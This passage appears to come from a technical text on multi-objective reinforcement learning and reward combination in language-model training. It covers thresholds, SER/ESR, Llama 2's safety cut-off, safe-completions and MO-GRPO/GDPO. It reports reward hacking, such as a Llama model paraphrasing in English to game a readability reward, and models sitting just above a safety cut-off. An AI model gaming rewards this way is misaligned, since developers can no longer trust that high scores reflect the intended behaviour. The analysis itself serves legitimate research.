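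The same calculation predicts how a change of units affects the rules. Multiplying the task reward by 100 adds nearly the same constant to both logarithms, so SFELLA should still choose the careful option. Dividing the impact reward by ten reduces the penalty for the risk to about 0.03, so SFELLA should choose to carry both. The experiments were consistent with these predictions. SFELLA scored 36 after training at every scale of the task reward, from a hundredth to a hundred times the original, but only 16 when the impact reward was a tenth as large.

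The thresholded agent behaved similarly, also scoring 36 at every task scale and falling to 27.6 with the smaller impact reward, presumably because the risk now lay within the fixed threshold. In Doors, the same change reduced the thresholded agent's score to 25 because it left the doors open, while SFELLA still scored 43. In Sokoban, both agents scored −4 with the smaller impact reward. Multiplying the impact reward by ten instead raised SFELLA's score there to 40, so its defeat in Sokoban depended on the original units.

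The researchers had expected SFELLA to cope better than the threshold with changes in scale, especially of the impact reward, but the evidence was mixed. Across the 16 combinations of world and impact scale, SFELLA scored significantly better during training in six and worse in two. (The researchers' text gives five better results, but their table marks six.) Across the 16 combinations of world and task scale, it was better in ten and worse in five, three of them in Sokoban.

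To test whether SFELLA's smoothness explained its success, they also rounded its inputs to increasingly coarse steps. In Breakable Bottles, performance fell as the steps grew, eventually dropping below that of the threshold method. The comparison somewhat favours the threshold method, because its threshold already suited the task, whereas nobody had adjusted the positions of SFELLA's steps.

In another test, which had no threshold, agents collected food and drink from different tiles, and collecting one depleted the other. The plain-sum agent settled on a single resource because moving between the two lowered its total. Agents with ELA's curve or SFELLA's collected both. A later version of the test added a tile that yielded gold at the expense of food and drink. When each step on that tile yielded 1.6 gold, 16 times the initial value, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there,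 compared with 40 for an agent with ELA's curve. The ELA agent even visited the tile less often once a step yielded more than about 0.4 gold, because gains beyond the first few hardly raised its score, while the losses of food and drink still counted in full.

### Choosing between a ranking and a curve

The threshold suits a designer who knows what level is required, can measure it accurately, and gains nothing from exceeding it. A shelf with a known load limit is a good example, as long as the limit already includes a safety margin. *Lexicographic multiobjective reinforcement learning* describes maximising performance subject to a safety constraint as a natural use for ranked objectives. The ranking also protects against an outsized task reward, since no task reward, however large, can make up for violating the first threshold. The designer should check that the agent can reach that threshold,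 and decide what it should do when it can't.

A curve is better when nobody knows the right threshold, or when mistakes during learning are harmful. It also works better with a long list of objectives, since Smith and colleagues expect that dozens of strict ones would usually leave the agent doing nothing. But SFELLA's logarithm is unbounded, so a large enough reward can outweigh some loss of safety. The researchers consider this an advantage when the stakes are unusually high and some risk is justified. If the agent must never trade an objective away, it is a reason to use the ranking, or at least to cap the gains.

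Designers also mix the two approaches, which can produce a rule that fits neither. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas that must pass nine yes-or-no checks. Five are primary, such as feasibility and grounding, and four are secondary. The reward is meant to be lexicographic. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, the reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine, to give the model more guidance early in training.

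If each passed check counts as 1, the published formula gives 5 points to an idea that passes everything and 7 to an idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones. Passing a fourth primary check would reduce the second idea's reward to 4, so the reward can push the model away from the priorities it is meant to enforce. Adding 4 points to every idea that passes at least four primary checks would restore the intended order, because those ideas would then get at least 8 points and all others at most 7.

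## Whether the score applies to each moment, each episode or the average

A greenhouse agent that supplies 60 units of water one day and none the next averages 30 units a day. It meets a target of at least 30 units on average, but fails a target of at least 30 units every day on half the days. The designer can average the levels and then score the result, or score each day and then average the scores.

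The order of scoring and averaging usually affects the result when the score uses a curve or a step, but not when it is a weighted sum of raw amounts. The table compares the alternating agent with one that supplies 30 units every day.

| Score for water | Average daily score, steady agent | Average daily score, alternating agent | Score of the average level, either agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points at 30 units or more | 10 | 5 | 10 |
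| Square root of the level | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Straight line from 0 at 20 units to 1 at 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Scoring each day doesn't always favour the steady agent. On the straight line, 30 units earns only a quarter of a full score, while the alternating agent gets a full score every second day. Alternating can never score higher than a steady supply with the same average if the curve is concave over its whole length, but this curve is not concave because it is flat up to 20 units and then rises.

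### Two ways to score a policy

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a day in the greenhouse. The return is what the agent collects on each objective during that episode. If G is the list of returns, u the scoring rule and E the average over many episodes, the designer can maximise either of these:

score of the expected return = u(E[G])

expected score of the return = E[u(G)]

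Applying the score to the average return is usually called scalarised expected return (SER), and averaging the scores of individual episodes is called expected scalarised return (ESR). Hayes and colleagues report that most research on agents with several objectives uses SER, while game theory mostly uses ESR. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, add that researchers often don't state which they use.

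The right choice depends on whether a good episode can make up for a bad one. If one dry day kills the plants, the designer should score each day. If the owner has a yearly budget for electricity, cheap days can offset expensive ones, so the designer should score the average. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the possible outcomes of that treatment, because good results for other patients can't make up for a bad result of their own.

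*AETDICE* (2026) notes that the score applied to an average is typically concave, to promote balance between objectives. But balancing the averages doesn't help when each day counts separately, as with the daily coin toss between pumping and planting.

### Three timescales in one workplace

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) discusses a third option, scoring each step separately and adding up the scores. This suits harm that happens in a single moment. In a car, for example, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a collision, and many light bumps do less harm than one severe crash.

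They argue that one problem can need all three options. In their example, three employees share three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus the employee's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus noise. Each employee's score falls steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day or 400 in a month, and the agent adds up the three employees' scores.

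If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled the mildest, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8 units, ignoring the noise. An agent that scored each day mostly kept to this arrangement, which gives the most skilled employee 525 units over a month. An agent that scored each month moved people between tasks so that everyone ended near 400, though this sometimes exceeded the daily limit. An agent that scored the average month protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the least skilled. When the researchers multiplied the scores for all three timescales, the agent gave the least skilled employee the most toxic task even more often.

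Timing probably doesn't explain all of these differences. No schedule keeps all three employees below 400 units. By the published formula, the fairest schedule gives each about 406 units, for a total monthly score of about 1.4. Giving the least skilled employee the most toxic task every day earns nearly 2, because the other two score almost 1 each. That schedule scores higher whether the formula is applied to each month or to the average month, so the agent that balanced the doses had apparently not found the best policy for its own score. Mertens and his co-authors trained each agent with a different algorithm, ran each experiment only three times, and present the results as an illustration.

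The sacrifice comes from adding S-shaped scores across employees. Multiplying the employees' scores instead would favour the fairer schedule. Multiplying scores across timescales doesn't prevent the sacrifice, because the formula has already added the employees' scores within each timescale.

### Why the agent has to remember its total

An agent that maximises the score of a whole episode needs a record of the rewards it has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two objectives, where the score is the lower of the two totals. The first step adds 4 to one objective, chosen at random. On the second step, the agent chooses which objective receives another 4. With a record of the first reward, it can choose the other objective and always score 4. If it has only the step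 number, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

Ordinary value learning doesn't keep this memory of past rewards, because it relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. The agent can ignore past rewards when the score is linear, since they add the same amount to every option, but with a non-linear score they can change which option is best.

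Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show that the better option can depend on the totals an agent has already accumulated. In their example, the score is the product of two totals. The first option adds 1 to each total, and the second adds 10 to the first total and nothing to the second. An agent with 0 on both totals should take the first option, which scores 1 rather than 0. An agent with 0 on the first total and 10 on the second should take the second option, which scores 100 rather than 11.

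They prove that the agent doesn't need its full history to choose well. It needs only the current state s, the accumulated rewards R and the number of steps left t. Without discounting, the best achievable score is

V(s, R, t) = max over actions a of E[V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)]

where r(s, a) is the list of rewards for the next action and s′ is the state it leads to. When no steps are left, V(s, R, 0) = u(R). The agent thus applies the score once, at the end, to everything it has collected.

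Sometimes the state already contains the total, as when the greenhouse agent can read the water level from a gauge. Vamplew and Foale note that the agent also does not need to remember the total if it is the same every time the agent reaches a given state, for example when rewards come only at the end.

### Playing for the final result

In a football match, only the sign of the final goal difference matters. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) studies this kind of score for teams of robots. In its simplified match of 120 steps, the team chooses one of three ways to play at each step.

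| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that maximises its expected goal difference always chooses the balanced play. It wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and draws the rest. A team that follows the best policy for the final result wins about 50%, loses 35% and draws 15%. It attacks when it is far enough behind, defends when it is far enough ahead, and otherwise chooses the balanced play. As time runs out, it switches at smaller leads and deficits.

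The last step shows why. If the team is one goal behind, the offensive play has a 25% chance of saving a draw, compared with 5% for the balanced play. Conceding again makes no difference, because a two-goal defeat counts the same as a one-goal defeat. If the team is one goal ahead, the offensive play fails to hold the win 50% of the time, compared with 2% for the defensive play.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random matches in which the opponent was more likely to score, whatever the team did. With a win worth 1 and a defeat worth −1, the policies that maximised goal difference averaged −0.07, and those that maximised the final result averaged 0.20.

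This is good strategy in football, but it could be dangerous in the greenhouse. Suppose the designer rewards the agent only if the week's water reaches 280 units. On the last day, the agent can use a reliable pump that adds 40 units or an unreliable one that adds 20 or 60 with equal probability. If it needs 40 more units, it uses the reliable pump. If it needs 60, it uses the unreliable pump, because the reliable one would leave it 20 units short. It would do so even if the bad outcome were a burst pipe that drained the whole week's supply, because missing the target by 280 units scores the same as missing it by 20.

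Conversely, once an agent finds a policy that reaches an easy threshold, it has no reason to look for a better one. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) describes an agent that needs 200 points in 1,000 steps. It may settle into moving back and forth between a square worth half a point and one worth nothing, which earns almost 250 points, even though staying on the first square would earn nearly twice as much.

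Tracking the score and the time takes computation, but a team can skip much of it early in the match. In a test on 60 of the random matches, teams that ignored the final result until 80 steps remained averaged 0.161, compared with 0.170 for the exact solution. They needed fewer than half as many combinations of situation, time and score as the exact solution did.

### The cost of planning for a curved score

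Peng and colleagues turned their equation into an algorithm called RAVI, which starts at the last time step and works backwards. Goal differences are whole numbers, but accumulated rewards can take any value, so RAVI rounds each total down to a multiple of a fixed amount. They prove that with fine enough rounding, the resulting policy comes as close to the best possible score as the designer likes.

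The proof requires a smooth score, one that changes only slightly when the totals change slightly. A step score isn't smooth, because rounding 30.1 units down to 29 could turn success into failure. The algorithm still runs with a step score, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

The number of objectives is another limit. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and totals rounded to whole numbers, two objectives give about 10,000 combinations of totals, and five give about 10 billion.

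In one test, a simulated taxi served between two and five queues of passengers, with each queue as a separate objective. A taxi trained on the plain average of the objectives had a geometric mean of 0 in every setting, which means it always left at least one queue without rides. With five queues, RAVI reached a geometric mean of 2.31, while the next-best method reached 1.18.

RAVI did not always score highest. When the score was the minimum over two queues, RAVI reached 3.0, while a simpler method that gave each queue a fixed share of the time averaged 4.1. RAVI therefore missed the optimum there, possibly because the researchers used coarser rounding than their guarantee requires.

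### Rewards after training has ended

Engineers can usually remove the equipment that measures rewards once they have trained an agent and fixed its policy. Vamplew and Foale point out that they can't do this if the policy depends on accumulated reward, because the agent must keep its total up to date even after it stops learning. A robot with such a policy that learned to fold clothes or handle liquids using motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras would need them wherever it worked. If one of them failed, the robot might be unable to choose its next action, even if it could still see its surroundings clearly.

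They suggest training a model to predict the rewards, using the rewards recorded during training. This works less well when the rewards are random. In their two-step example, the first step gives rewards of either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, so the model predicts the average, 2 and 2. That prediction is always wrong and doesn't help the agent choose the next objective, so the agent's average score falls from 4 to 2.

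A second version of the example adds a path that always ends with 3 on each objective. An agent with access to the true rewards should avoid this path, because it can score 4 by other routes. An agent that will have only predictions should take the path and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers train the agent on the predicted rewards from the start if they know the true rewards will be unavailable later.

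### Space Traders

When the score applies to the average over many episodes, an agent that remembers everything in the current episode may still not know enough to choose the best action. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley show this with a small problem called Space Traders. An agent takes a shipment from its home planet, A, to planet B, and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. A failure ends the journey. The agent should be as fast as possible on average while completing at least 88% of its journeys.

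With three options on each leg, there are nine fixed plans. The table gives the success rate and average time of each.

| Outward route | Return by indirect route | Return by direct route | Return by teleporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22.0 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12.0 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.6 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleporter | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.7 | 72.3%, 0 |

Three plans meet the threshold, and the fastest goes out by the direct route and returns by the indirect one. Ordinary value learning, combined with a rule that puts the success threshold first and speed second, tends to choose the reverse. The direct route back from planet B has a 90% chance of success and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it. Only the indirect outward route then keeps the overall success rate above 88%. The agent's plan has the same success rate as the best plan but takes 5.4 units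 longer.

Remembering the rewards so far doesn't help, because the success reward comes only at the end of the journey. An agent that arrives at B has received none, whichever route it took. To choose correctly, it would need to consider the journeys that failed before reaching B.

Scoring each journey separately would remove this difficulty but also change the instruction. A single journey either succeeds or fails, so to guarantee that every journey met the threshold, the agent would have to use the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units.

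Ding and colleagues tested four methods on the problem, with 20 training runs of 20,000 journeys each. They repeated the tests with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero. The learning rate sets how far each new result changes the agent's estimates, so lowering it reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky streaks. The table shows how many runs ended with the best plan.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
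|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value learning | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failed journeys | 10 | 20 |
| Tracking journeys that never reach B | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a complete plan at the start | 14 | 20 |

With a falling learning rate, ordinary value learning ended with the wrong, slower plan in all 20 runs, while the other methods became reliable. With a constant rate, a few lucky journeys could push the estimated success of a bad plan above 88%. In one run, the agent temporarily preferred the direct route both ways, which succeeds only 81% of the time.

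The penalty works because the agent adds up the expected reward of each action it takes. If the penalty for a failure is 1 point, the direct outward route has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the agent's total when it reaches B reflects the risk it took. But when Ding and colleagues added a stop on that route, so that the failure came one step later, none of the 20 runs found the best plan.

Tracking the journeys that never reach B failed a further test. The researchers swapped the travel times of the two legs, which made it faster to go out by the indirect route and return by the direct one. The method still chose the original plan in 15 of 20 runs, and in all 20 with a falling learning rate. Its success on the first version is therefore weak evidence that it handles such problems well in general.

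Choosing a complete plan at the start avoids the problem at B, but only small tasks have few enough plans to compare. Two planets with three routes each give nine plans, and ten planets would give 59,049.

Another option is to adjust the whole policy at once, but methods that do this tend to produce policies that choose partly at random. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that the agent could do better than the best fixed plan by going out by teleporter on 65% of journeys and by the indirect route on the rest, and always returning by the indirect route. It would then complete 90.25% of its journeys, taking 13.2 units of time on average. But a customer whose shipment went by teleporter would have only an 85% chance of receiving it.

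## Combining rewards when training language models

Developers of language models often want an answer to be helpful, safe, reasonably short and in the right format. During training, the model writes one or more answers to each prompt, and separate graders score them on each objective. A short program can check length and format. Helpfulness and safety usually need a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. A rule then combines the scores into one reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Most methods also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting version. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero if both versions give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

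A language model's objectives compete even though they don't share a fixed amount of time. More detail can make an answer more helpful but less safe. Longer reasoning can make an answer more accurate but push it over a length limit.

### Llama 2's cut-off

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A single one would have had to pick the better answer and also recognise malicious prompts. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and a piecewise rule chooses between them:

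reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might lead to an unsafe answer. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal keyless cars. The table compares the rule with a plain average, using invented scores for five possible answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Llama 2, no tag | Llama 2, tag |
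|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Overview with some specifics | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Most of the steps | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Complete instructions | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average gives a bare refusal the same score as complete instructions. If the prompt isn't tagged, Llama 2's rule gives the highest reward to an answer with most of the steps, because its safety score of 0.20 is above the 0.15 cut-off and so no longer counts. A model trained on such prompts can end up giving answers with safety scores just above 0.15. If the prompt is tagged, helpfulness doesn't count, so the refusal and the overview get the same reward, even though the overview is more useful.

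Meta chose the cut-off of 0.15 by checking it against a test set. About 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. On an untagged prompt, the unsafe answers above the cut-off receive their full helpfulness score, so the rule depends heavily on dangerous prompts being tagged.

The developers convert the chosen score x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), and rescale the results. They found that this made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty. The logit is steep near 1, so the model can gain as much by improving an excellent answer as by improving a mediocre one. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the logit, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

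The latest of these models won more than 60% of its comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge. It had gone through five rounds of training with fresh data, so it is impossible to say how much the piecewise rule contributed.

### Stopping where a reward begins to mislead

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so a higher score can eventually mean a worse answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this by training a model against one reward model and scoring its answers with a stronger one. With enough training, the scores from the stronger reward model can fall.

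In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for this turning point in two rewards at once. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's wording matches a person's reply. The other measures whether the model's reply has the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information. Instead of human judges, they used an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety.

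When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points found separately and worked better as targets.

Their most successful method then stopped maximising the rewards. It keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each reward at its target:

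minimise the KL divergence, subject to average reward i = θᵢ for every i

where θᵢ is the proxy point of reward i. The weights on the rewards are multipliers that the algorithm adjusts during training. In this version they can become negative, which pushes a reward down when it is above its target. Each reward is thus a homeostatic objective, since too much of it counts as bad.

This method scored better than a fixed weighted sum, although the researchers had used ten trial runs to find good weights for the sum. It was also more stable when trained for three times as long. A version that set only a minimum for each reward came close, but its intent score kept rising past the proxy point. Another version maximised the weighted sum subject to an upper limit on each reward. It did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

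The model settles at the target by design, so the result depends on choosing the right target. When the researchers set the targets 10% too low, performance improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. When they set them 10% too high, the model went past the point where the rewards were useful. Finding the right targets requires repeatedly checking the true measure of quality, which would be expensive if people had to supply it. The researchers also tried a search that adjusts the targets during a single run. It saved a lot of computation, but the range of workable targets was small in this task, so the search may have started near a good answer.

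*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a single reward model built from a language model, and again needs a stronger "gold" model to locate the proxy point. Another remedy is to combine several reward models that estimate the same objective. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this reduces reward hacking. But combining them doesn't determine how to trade helpfulness against safety, which are separate objectives.

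### Making a sum mean "good on all counts"

The usual kind of reward model has no natural zero. Only differences between its scores have a meaning. If one answer scores r and another scores r′, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is σ(r − r′), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this to build a combined reward. For each objective i, the designer picks a reference answer that is good enough and has the score refᵢ. The reward is then

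Σ ln σ(rᵢ − refᵢ)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on one objective. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every objective.

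In the researchers' example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw rewards add up to 4.4 for both answers, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The chances multiply to 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy under the plain sum leaves the two answers' relative probability unchanged, while the best policy under the transformed sum multiplies the probability of the balanced answer relative to the other by 1.8.

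The transformation also restores diminishing returns. Its slope equals the chance of losing to the reference, so it is close to 1 for very bad answers and close to 0 for very good ones. For the answer with 45% and 99% chances of winning, a small gain in the weaker raw reward raises the transformed total 55 times as much as the same gain in the stronger. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance on a single objective would make an answer about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one. This matters because a learned reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably.

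This curve has no cut-off, but the model gains little extra reward by going far beyond the reference. The designer therefore sets the trade-off by choosing references instead of weights. If the designer lowers the reference for safety, safety scores saturate sooner and training concentrates on helpfulness. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers from the original model and took the 85th percentile. They set lower references when combining the two, reasoning that a model is less likely to saturate the reward early when it has to do well on both objectives at once.

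The researchers tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger, separate evaluator scored it above the original model's median on both. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of nine weighted sums at every strength of the KL penalty. It also produced more wins when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers by combined reward. That procedure leaves little room for reward hacking, so they attribute most of the gain there to the better combination rule.

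When models were trained on one objective at a time, the transformation also reduced some shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling users to consult a professional. In a test on helpfulness, both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, and applying the curve without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

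### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's o3 model learned to decide whether to refuse a request largely from the intent the request seemed to show. It gave details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering problem, and refused when the same question was blunter. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. It grades the answer rather than the request:

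reward = helpfulness score × safety score

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer's safety score is 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy, between 0 and 1 for a minor violation, and 1 if the answer complies. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. Counting explanations and alternatives as helpful rewards the model for improving on a bare refusal, which Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts did not do.

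For the five answers about car theft, the products are 0.10, 0.59, 0.68, 0.19 and 0.10. The bare refusal and the complete instructions both get low rewards. But the overview with some specifics, which has a safety score of 0.85, gets a higher reward than the almost fully compliant overview. The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but a product doesn't enforce strict adherence, because lowering the safety score from 1 to 0.9 increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by more than 11%.

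A model can therefore settle on answers that slightly violate the policy. How often this happens depends on the safety grader. If every permitted answer scores 1 and the score drops steeply beyond the policy's limit, the model gains little by crossing it. The model can still gain by going right up to the limit, which is what OpenAI wants if the policy is already cautious enough.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways, one of which was a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method improved safety for dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful ends, and kept it about the same for the rest. But it produced slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less serious. Among safe answers,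 average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

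Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether multiplying works better than, say, taking the minimum, because Yuan and colleagues changed the example answers, the grading of partial violations and the credit for alternatives along with the formula. Later work continues to move away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change when the model refuses, but adjusts its internal activity as it answers so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

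### Rubrics, vetoes and caps

Many tasks have no single correct answer that a program could check. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of specific checks, and have a language model mark each one. EvoIdeator's nine checks for scientific ideas are such a rubric.

Suppose a rubric for medical advice has ten checks, one of which is that the answer does not recommend a dangerous dose. If the reward is the share of checks passed, a dangerous answer that passes the other nine scores 0.9, while a safe answer that passes eight scores 0.8. The designer can prevent this with a veto, which multiplies the reward by 0 if the answer fails the dose check.

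The designer can also let the reward saturate, for example by giving full marks for passing eight of ten checks. This removes the incentive to pad an already good answer to earn the last two points. But the model may then stop at eight, and it will tend to skip the two hardest checks. If these are the same two each time, the rubric effectively has only eight checks.

A veto also creates a cutoff, at the worst answer the grader still passes. If every answer the model tries fails the critical check, learning can stall, as it can wherever the reward stays at 0. Giving partial credit for less serious failures avoids this, but it allows the same small compromises as multiplying the scores.

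### How the reward that varies most takes over

Even a carefully chosen sum can change its meaning during training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards and computes its advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's totals

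Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so a reward that hardly varies has little influence, however important it is.

Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence, and each receives one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The last two columns give each translation's advantage when the algorithm adds the two rewards and then normalises the sum within the group, and when it normalises each reward within the group before adding them.

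| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Sum first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.39 | −1.16 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.93 | −0.06 |

Readability varies about three times as much as accuracy here. Summing the rewards gives the least accurate translation the largest push upwards and the most accurate none. Normalising each reward separately gives the largest push to the most accurate translation.

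Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each reward influences the update. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the total. In their simulation, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost completely determines what the model learns. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately, which gives both a correlation of 0.71.

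A large variance may also be mostly noise. In another test, an agent chose among 50 options, each of which gave three rewards with the same underlying quality but very different amounts of random variation. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two steadier rewards, which were more informative, while MO-GRPO improved on all three.

Ichihara and colleagues then trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese.

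| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, MO-GRPO | Readability before | Readability, GRPO | Readability, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

GRPO raised readability at the expense of accuracy in all three. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided Japanese altogether. In one example it paraphrased the English sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. This crowding out is also reward hacking, because the readability score wasn't designed for English text.

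A separate language model judged the trained models' translations against those of the untrained models. It preferred the GRPO versions 66%, 53% and 36% of the time, in the order of the table, and the MO-GRPO versions 77%, 89% and 69%. The result for Qwen is puzzling because MO-GRPO barely changed either of its scores. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures, so its preferences are only weak evidence that MO-GRPO did better because it balanced the rewards better.

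### Different rewards with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem with summing rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the first answer earns nothing and the second satisfies one objective, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second satisfies both objectives, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

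Their method normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does. The answer that satisfies both objectives then has an advantage of 1.41, twice as large as before. Next, the method normalises the combined advantages across all prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without this second step, training occasionally failed.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't preserve every difference between answers. The paper gives an example in which three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, and claims that the advantages are no longer zero. Each normalised reward is nonzero, but with equal weights the two sum to zero for every answer, so the answers still tie, as they do when the raw rewards are added.

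Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on learning to call software tools. The model received a reward from −3 to 3 for making the right calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the right format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. A model twice as large gained less. They also tried a variant of GRPO, used by other developers, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and correct formatting fell to 0%. The correctness reward has the wider range in both versions of GRPO, so its range alone can't explain the drop.

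The largest gain was in mathematics, where one reward was for a correct answer and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition.

| Model | Correct before | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long before | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
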